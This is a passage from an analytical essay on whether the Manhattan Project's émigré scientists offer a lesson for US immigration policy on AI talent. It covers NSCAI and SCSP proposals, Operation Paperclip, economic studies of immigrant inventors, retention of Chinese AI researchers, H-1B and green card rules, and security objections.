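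NSCAI closed in October 2021, and that month Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that carries on its themes. In July 2022 he and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote an article in *Foreign Policy* calling for a "million talents" programme. The name is similar to that of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme that recruits scientists from abroad.

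SCSP's *Talent Memo* (2025), addressed to President Trump, proposes lifting the green card caps for exceptional talent. Unlike NSCAI's plan for PhDs, it would not help ordinary graduates but could help people without a doctorate, since SCSP thinks an advanced degree "may not fully capture every individual's potential or productivity". Exceptional talent is harder to verify than a degree, so an official would have to judge each case, which is what NSCAI had disliked about the O-1.

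The memo does not use the example of the émigré physicists. SCSP bases its appeal on China's spending to train and recruit an AI workforce, and on the prospect that AI will soon transform what it means to have a job. The memo presents immigration alongside retraining American workers and bringing more technologists into government.

### Those who draw the comparison

The analogy comes mostly from essays and opinion columns. Hoff and Kessler, who work at the Reagan Institute, start from the film *Oppenheimer*. They credit foreign-born scientists with helping to win the war and creating the nuclear deterrent that still protects the country, then turn to Einstein's chances in today's H-1B lottery. Einstein is an odd choice for an argument about the bomb, since he signed the 1939 letter to Roosevelt but never joined the project.

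The American Bazaar goes further, calling the exodus America's gain "because we welcomed them". Its column says about 2,600 scientists and scholars left Germany in the first year. That is more than twice the 1,145 dismissals Hartshorne counted in German higher education over three years, so the figure must either include many people outside the universities or be too high. The column's list of the émigré elite includes Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, but Britain had taken in both, and Fuchs gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. An article in The New Atlantis also makes the comparison, as does the journalist Garrett Graff, who published an oral history of the bomb in 2025.

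In the podcast *Manhattan Project Lessons for AI and US-China Talent Competition* (2025), Jack Burnham says that China regards the Manhattan Project as a key lesson in using international talent for national ends, above all in AI. On his account, the United States recruited theoretical physicists who were fleeing the Nazis, which gave it a scientific reserve to draw on for the bomb, and it kept funding basic science after the war. "Reserve" is a good description, because most of the émigrés had been at American or British universities for years before anyone needed them for a weapon. But no government planned this, so if Chinese officials take the episode as a model of state recruitment, they are crediting Washington with foresight it did not have.

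An essay in War on the Rocks draws on a harsher episode, in which the Soviet Union had by the late 1940s forced hundreds of German scientists to work on its own bomb at a secret institute near Sukhumi, in Georgia. The essay argues that managing talent will matter far more in the race for advanced AI than tracking computing clusters or controlling chip exports, and that the policy should be "ruthlessly pragmatic". The Soviet example shows that a state can get useful work out of scientists who would rather be elsewhere, but it has little bearing on visas, because they only matter to people who can choose where to go.

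Other bodies reach similar proposals from present-day evidence, without depending on the precedent of the émigrés who worked on the bomb. In the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024), a committee sponsored by the Defense Department starts from the fact that the American STEM workforce depends on foreigners as well as Americans, and will for the foreseeable future. AIP reported that the committee compared recruitment programmes in allied countries with those of China, Russia and Iran, and called for a whole-of-government strategy. Caribbean American Weekly's *National Academy Calls for More Immigrant Visas, No Per-Country Limit* reports that it asked Congress for more employment green cards, no per-country caps on skilled immigrants, and more support for training Americans in science. The Institute for Progress' *11 recommendations to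 recruit the world's top AI talent* (2025) likewise begins with the make-up of the AI workforce and the growing waits in the immigration system.

### Paperclip as the model

Neufeld also cites the bomb, but he models his most specific proposal on Operation Paperclip, under which the American military brought over about 1,600 German scientists and engineers after the war, among them the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. He wants a government office to scout for outstanding scientists abroad and bring them in, with the 80 green cards a year already mentioned. The proposal on rebuilding.tech credits the Paperclip recruits with winning the space race. It also cites the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, which offered green cards to weapons scientists and others from the former Soviet Union, partly to keep them from working for hostile states.

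Paperclip fits this proposal better than the Manhattan Project does. In the 1930s universities and private committees chose the scholars, and the government mostly obstructed their efforts. After 1945 government officers drew up lists of scientists, found them and moved them. But many of the Paperclip scientists had served the Nazi state that the earlier émigrés had fled. They also came from a defeated country under occupation, so they had few better offers. A scouting office today would approach people with good jobs and several countries to choose from.

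Neufeld's example of what America loses without such an office is Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer with a doctorate from MIT. Arikan went back to Turkey and invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, which the Chinese company Huawei then used in its 5G technology. According to the proposal, the United States could have denied China its lead in 5G by recruiting him. That seems doubtful, because Arikan published the codes in an open journal in 2009, and Huawei could have read the paper wherever he lived. Huawei saw the value of the idea early and paid for its development, and recruiting Arikan would have helped America only if an American company had done the same.

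### What became of the proposals

NSCAI had more success with the executive branch than with Congress. In May 2021 the Biden administration dropped a plan to abolish the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets founders stay temporarily. The commission had wanted the government to use the rule. In January 2022 the immigration service issued guidance on how scientists and engineers could meet the O-1 criteria. That February the House passed a bill that would have created an entrepreneur visa and exempted people with STEM doctorates from the green card limits. Negotiators left both provisions out of the resulting law, the CHIPS and Science Act, which passed in August. The annual limit on employment green cards is still 140,000.

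The second Trump administration has mostly moved in the other direction. In September 2025 the president issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The charge was to last twelve months unless he extended it. The immigration service later said that it did not apply to most people already in the United States who were changing status, such as foreign students taking a first job. Universities had to pay it even though they are exempt from the H-1B cap, so it applied to the kind of appointment that took Bethe from Europe to Cornell. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in December 2025 a federal judge in Washington ruled that the president had the power to impose the charge. The Chamber appealed.

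The H-1B visa lottery has also changed. Under a rule that took effect in February 2026, a candidate in the highest of four wage bands gets four entries and a candidate in the lowest gets one. A candidate's band depends on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area, so the rule raises the odds for senior staff and lowers them for new graduates.

Student visas may matter more than either change. Neufeld told Congress that universities are the "front door" for foreign talent and quoted the chair of a National Academies committee: "The United States has a talent recruitment program. It's called graduate school." In mid-2025 the State Department stopped scheduling student visa interviews for several weeks, then resumed them with checks on applicants' social media. That August the Department of Homeland Security proposed admitting students for no more than four years at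 a time, which is shorter than many doctorates. In May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced that the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including some in "critical fields", the opposite of what NSCAI had advised. In August Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

In October 2026 the Labor Department suspended some companies from its green card programme. Most employers must show the department that no qualified American is available before they can sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence. Scientists of extraordinary ability can apply without that step, so the suspension hinders the companies' ordinary engineers more than it hinders the few people Neufeld's office would be looking for.

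## Whether the lesson carries over to AI

The Manhattan Project is a single, unusual case. Economists have used patents and published papers to try to measure more generally what foreign scientists add to American research. Most of their results favour admitting them, though the gains seem to depend on whether a field can expand.

### What economists have found

The best-known estimate of the émigrés' effect on US invention comes from chemistry. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied chemists because they patent much of what they invent, whereas the émigré physicists often did secret work and rarely patented it. Of the 166 classes of US patents in which German and Austrian academic chemists were active between 1920 and 1970, they compared the 60 in which émigrés to the United States held patents with the other 106. They counted only patents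 by American inventors. After 1933 the yearly average rose from about 149 to 287 patents per class in the émigré classes, but only from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for other influences, they estimated a gain of about 75 patents per class a year, or 31% of the comparison group's average.

The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to be planning American careers. That raised the estimate from 31% to 71%. But when the economists accounted for each patent class's earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant. The results also depend heavily on a few people, since only 13 of the émigrés held US patents. The New Atlantis quotes the 31% as a rise in patents by American inventors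 but omits that it applies only to the émigrés' fields.

Newcomers account for the increase. About 35% more inventors entered the émigré fields than the comparison predicts, and three-quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established inventors became no more productive, and some estimates show a slight decline. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents among them before 1933 and 568 afterwards. The émigrés seem to have mattered most by drawing new people into their subjects, which would not show up in a history of one wartime laboratory.

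Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, studied the opposite case, the quotas of the 1920s. The quotas exempted professors and students. Yet using data on the careers of 82,000 American scientists, they estimate that the country still lost 1,164 scientists from eastern and southern Europe, including 670 who would have come as students. After 1924, American scientists patented 30% less in the fields where those Europeans had been strong, relative to other fields. Canada, which had no such quotas, saw no similar decline. In this study, established American scientists did suffer, perhaps because they lost potential collaborators. The missing scientists' own patents explain only about 6% of the shortfall, so the estimate implies very large effects on everyone else, which makes its size harder to believe than its direction.

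*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran, provides the least encouraging evidence. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation and was strong in differential equations but weak in statistics, so some Americans had many new rivals and others had hardly any. Those whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' published less, and many moved to lesser institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers made up for this decline, but total American output grew little, if at all. Borjas and Doran attribute this largely to competition for a limited number of jobs and journal pages.

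*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration* (Kermani and McQuade, 2025) describes research on more recent immigrants that found much larger benefits. McQuade, Shai Bernstein and others studied patents from 1990 to 2016. People who had come to the United States at 20 or older made up 16% of inventors and produced 23% of patents. To estimate how much immigrants helped their colleagues, the economists looked at inventors whose collaborators died young. The survivors' output fell by about 16% when the dead colleague was an immigrant and by 9% when the colleague was born in the United States. Counting such effects, the economists attribute 32% of American innovation to immigrants. The drop in output after these deaths is good evidence that collaborators matter, but the national total depends on a model, and it does not measure how much another thousand visas would add.

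AI companies are probably more like the growing chemical fields than like academic mathematics, because they can create jobs when they find good people. Universities can't do this as easily, so foreign competition may hurt Americans seeking AI professorships more than those seeking company jobs.

### Who does AI research, and who stays

Immigrants founded 60% of the top American AI startups, according to Neufeld. Most figures on researchers come from samples of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Among researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 31% earned that degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. By 2022 the Chinese share was 38%, according to a Paulson Institute study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

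Most top foreign AI researchers in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. In 2022, *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found the same percentage in a wider group, with 87% of leading AI researchers in the country who were born or educated abroad having remained. Foreign graduates in general are much less likely to stay. Neufeld estimates that about one in four eventually gets an H-1B work visa.

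The United States has more trouble attracting new people. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the latest comparison, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, and the American share had fallen from 46.4% to 34.2%. The American share could have fallen without researchers leaving, because China has been training many more researchers and more of them now stay in the country.

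The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers credited on seven main papers from DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese AI companies, and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. This finding is consistent with the 87%, because people who write papers for a Chinese company would be expected to live mostly in China. But it means that more American visas would have had little effect on much of DeepSeek's staff, unless the United States had recruited them as students.

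### Does AI turn on a few people?

The best evidence that the lesson carries over to AI is Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who returned. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, went home, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and build on. Losing even ten researchers out of a hundred can matter if one of them starts a company like that. The other returnees included another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities.

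But a frontier model also needs chips, electricity and a lot of money. Ma and Yang see the contest over models as essentially a contest for talent, but they also note that the United States and China have different advantages in energy, chips and infrastructure. The United States has a large lead in access to the best chips. Chinese companies are much less far behind than that lead alone would predict, so good researchers evidently make up for some of the shortage. Still, most of the 356 authors would be easier to replace than Fermi.

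The comparison with the bomb also depends on which stage of the project is compared with AI. In 1940 two refugees, Frisch and Peierls, could sway a government with a memorandum, but by 1943 most of the money was going into factories. AI in 2026 looks more like the later period, because its basic methods are widely known and companies spend heavily on computing to improve the results. A new idea could still change the field, as the memorandum did, but nobody can predict which visa applicant will have it.

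AI systems are also doing a growing share of the research. A laboratory that automates routine work may need fewer ordinary researchers, while the few who choose the problems and can spot a false result become more valuable because each directs more work. That would favour Neufeld's 80 hand-picked scientists over a general expansion. If the systems learn to do the choosing and checking as well, even those few will matter less, and computing power will matter more. This complicates visa reform, because a foreign student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s. Admitting that student for the sake of AI research is partly a bet that human researchers will still be scarce then.

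### Einstein, Bethe and Szilard as applicants today

Hoff and Kessler gave Einstein an 11% chance in the H-1B lottery, but he would not have needed it. He came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1933 with a Nobel Prize, which by itself meets the test for an O-1 visa. The prize would also support a green card for extraordinary ability, which a scientist can apply for without an employer. The lottery odds have since improved to nearly one in four, with about 358,000 registrations for 85,000 places in 2025, and new weighting now makes them depend on salary.

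| Applicant | Situation | Likely routes today | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein in 1933, aged 54 | Nobel laureate with a research post | O-1, or a green card for extraordinary ability | Very little |
| Einstein in 1905, aged 26 | Patent clerk, almost unknown | H-1B, through the lottery if a company hired him and outside it if a university did | Finding an employer |
| Bethe in 1935, aged 28 | Job offer from Cornell | H-1B outside the cap, and probably an O-1 | The $100,000 charge, where it applies |
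| Szilard in 1938, aged about 40 | No settled post | A green card he could apply for himself, or an O-1 through an agent | Proving his ability on paper |

Bethe's case is fairly easy too. Cornell, as a university, is exempt from the H-1B cap, and by 28 he had published enough important physics to make a good case for an O-1. The obstacle to an H-1B would be the $100,000 charge, which would apply because he was coming from abroad and which a physics department might not pay for a junior appointment. Neufeld counts 14,000 people with doctorates and 5,000 physicians whom universities and other exempt employers recruited from abroad between 2017 and 2022 and who would probably not have come if the charge had existed then.

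Szilard would have had the most trouble immigrating under today's rules. An H-1B visa requires an employer, and he preferred to move between laboratories as a guest. He could have applied for a green card based on his own work, for extraordinary ability or under a waiver for people whose work serves the national interest. But the British Admiralty was keeping his patent on the chain reaction secret, so he could not have shown officials his best idea.

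None of the three would have faced the longest green card queues, which are for people born in India and China because the law limits each country's share. A physicist as good as Bethe but born in India could get the same job at Cornell and then wait many years for permanent residence. The total backlog exceeds a million approved petitions. Neufeld cites an estimate that each extra year of waiting makes a new PhD more than five percentage points less likely to stay. The rules also affect where people work while they wait. Only 7% of foreign-born PhDs have research jobs at startups, compared with 16% of those born in the United States, and one likely reason is that universities can offer H-1Bs without the lottery.

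So reform would mainly help people who are already in the country and are good at their work but not famous. It would do much less to add top researchers, since most of them stay anyway. The student visa probably matters more than the green card for bringing in new talent, and new foreign enrolment at American universities fell by 17% in 2025.

### Would they come, and could they be trusted?

Unlike Nazi Germany, China wants its researchers back, and a US visa would not attract those who prefer a good job there. The Thousand Talents Plan continues under the name Qiming, and China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, includes a new immigration system for foreign technical experts. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports that the number of scientists in all fields returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

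One reply is that some of the push now comes from the United States. Ma describes the shift towards China as both a push and a pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Sheehan and Zhuang mention visa delays, searches of researchers' devices and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. The 1920s quotas kept away even exempt students, so a hostile reception may deter people today even where the rules would admit them. American policy can change that reception, although it cannot make China a less attractive place to work.

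Security is the harder objection, and the bomb project supplies the main examples on both sides. Fuchs, a refugee and a Communist, joined T-Division at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The security checks missed him, but they also missed Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were born in New York and spied at Los Alamos. Meanwhile, the Army had Szilard followed, but the surveillance never showed that he was disloyal. In 1942 Groves drafted an order to intern him as an enemy alien, which the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, would not sign.

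Advocates of openness usually respond to the case of Fuchs by citing Qian Xuesen. Qian came from China in 1935, worked on rockets with von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a Communist and took away his security clearance. It ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years because he knew too much. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Qian's case shows that driving out a scientist can help a rival more than keeping him would have done, but not that the risk of spying is small. That risk may be larger for AI than it was for chemistry or mathematics, since someone who copies a trained model gets much of the benefit of the money spent making it.

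These cases support vetting people carefully for particular jobs, but only weakly support banning a nationality. Fuchs was a German who came through Britain. The government classed Fermi, an Italian citizen, as an enemy alien until October 1942, so a ban on enemy aliens would have shut him out while he was working on the chain reaction.

### The case for restriction

The best evidence for restriction comes from the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians. They were excellent and few in number, yet some Americans still lost their careers to them. A country might accept that in return for a large increase in total research output, but Borjas and Doran did not find one. If foreign graduates fill most of the places in AI doctorates and laboratories, fewer Americans may train for the work, and the country will depend on people whom a rival government is trying to recruit.

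Restrictionists also point out, as City Journal has, that Silicon Valley grew up when the foreign-born share of the population was unusually low. In 1970, two years after the founding of Intel, it was under 5%. This is a fair answer to the claim that American technology has always needed mass immigration, but a weaker one to the case for admitting a few thousand scientists, because a low national share can still include some very important people. The eight founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, the company from which much of the valley's chip industry descended, included Jean Hoerni from Switzerland and Eugene Kleiner from Austria. Andrew Grove, later Intel's chief executive, was a refugee from Hungary.

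Neufeld agrees with the restrictionists that outsourcing companies use the H-1B to bring in workers of middling skill and pay. He thinks the new weighted lottery may help those companies, because it compares salaries only within an occupation. On his reading, it favours a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 over a young paediatric surgeon earning $260,000. He estimates that choosing by pay alone would raise the programme's economic value by 88% over ten years without adding visas. That would suit AI companies, which pay very well, but universities and young founders would need another route.

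### The German bomb that was not coming

Many of the émigrés worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939, but German officials never backed a programme on the scale required. By the end of 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found documents showing how little the Germans had done. The Manhattan Project continued, and in August 1945 the United States used the bombs on Japan.

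AI differs in one respect, because people who want more researchers so that America stays ahead of China have a real rival in mind. Chinese companies release models not far behind the American ones. But staying ahead does not make a system safe. If the main danger is that developers will lose control of what they build, bringing more talented people to American laboratories could hasten it.

Supporters of admission can reply that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it, and that some of the newcomers would work on safety. Both are possible. But the first depends on the leader choosing to slow down, and the American government did not stop in 1944 when it learned that it had no competitor. Some of the émigrés did change their minds. Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of that year, once he knew there was no German bomb to deter. In June 1945 Franck chaired a committee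 that warned of an arms race and opposed a surprise attack on Japan. Szilard, who had helped to start the effort, organised a petition to the president in July, but by then the decision was no longer the scientists' to make.
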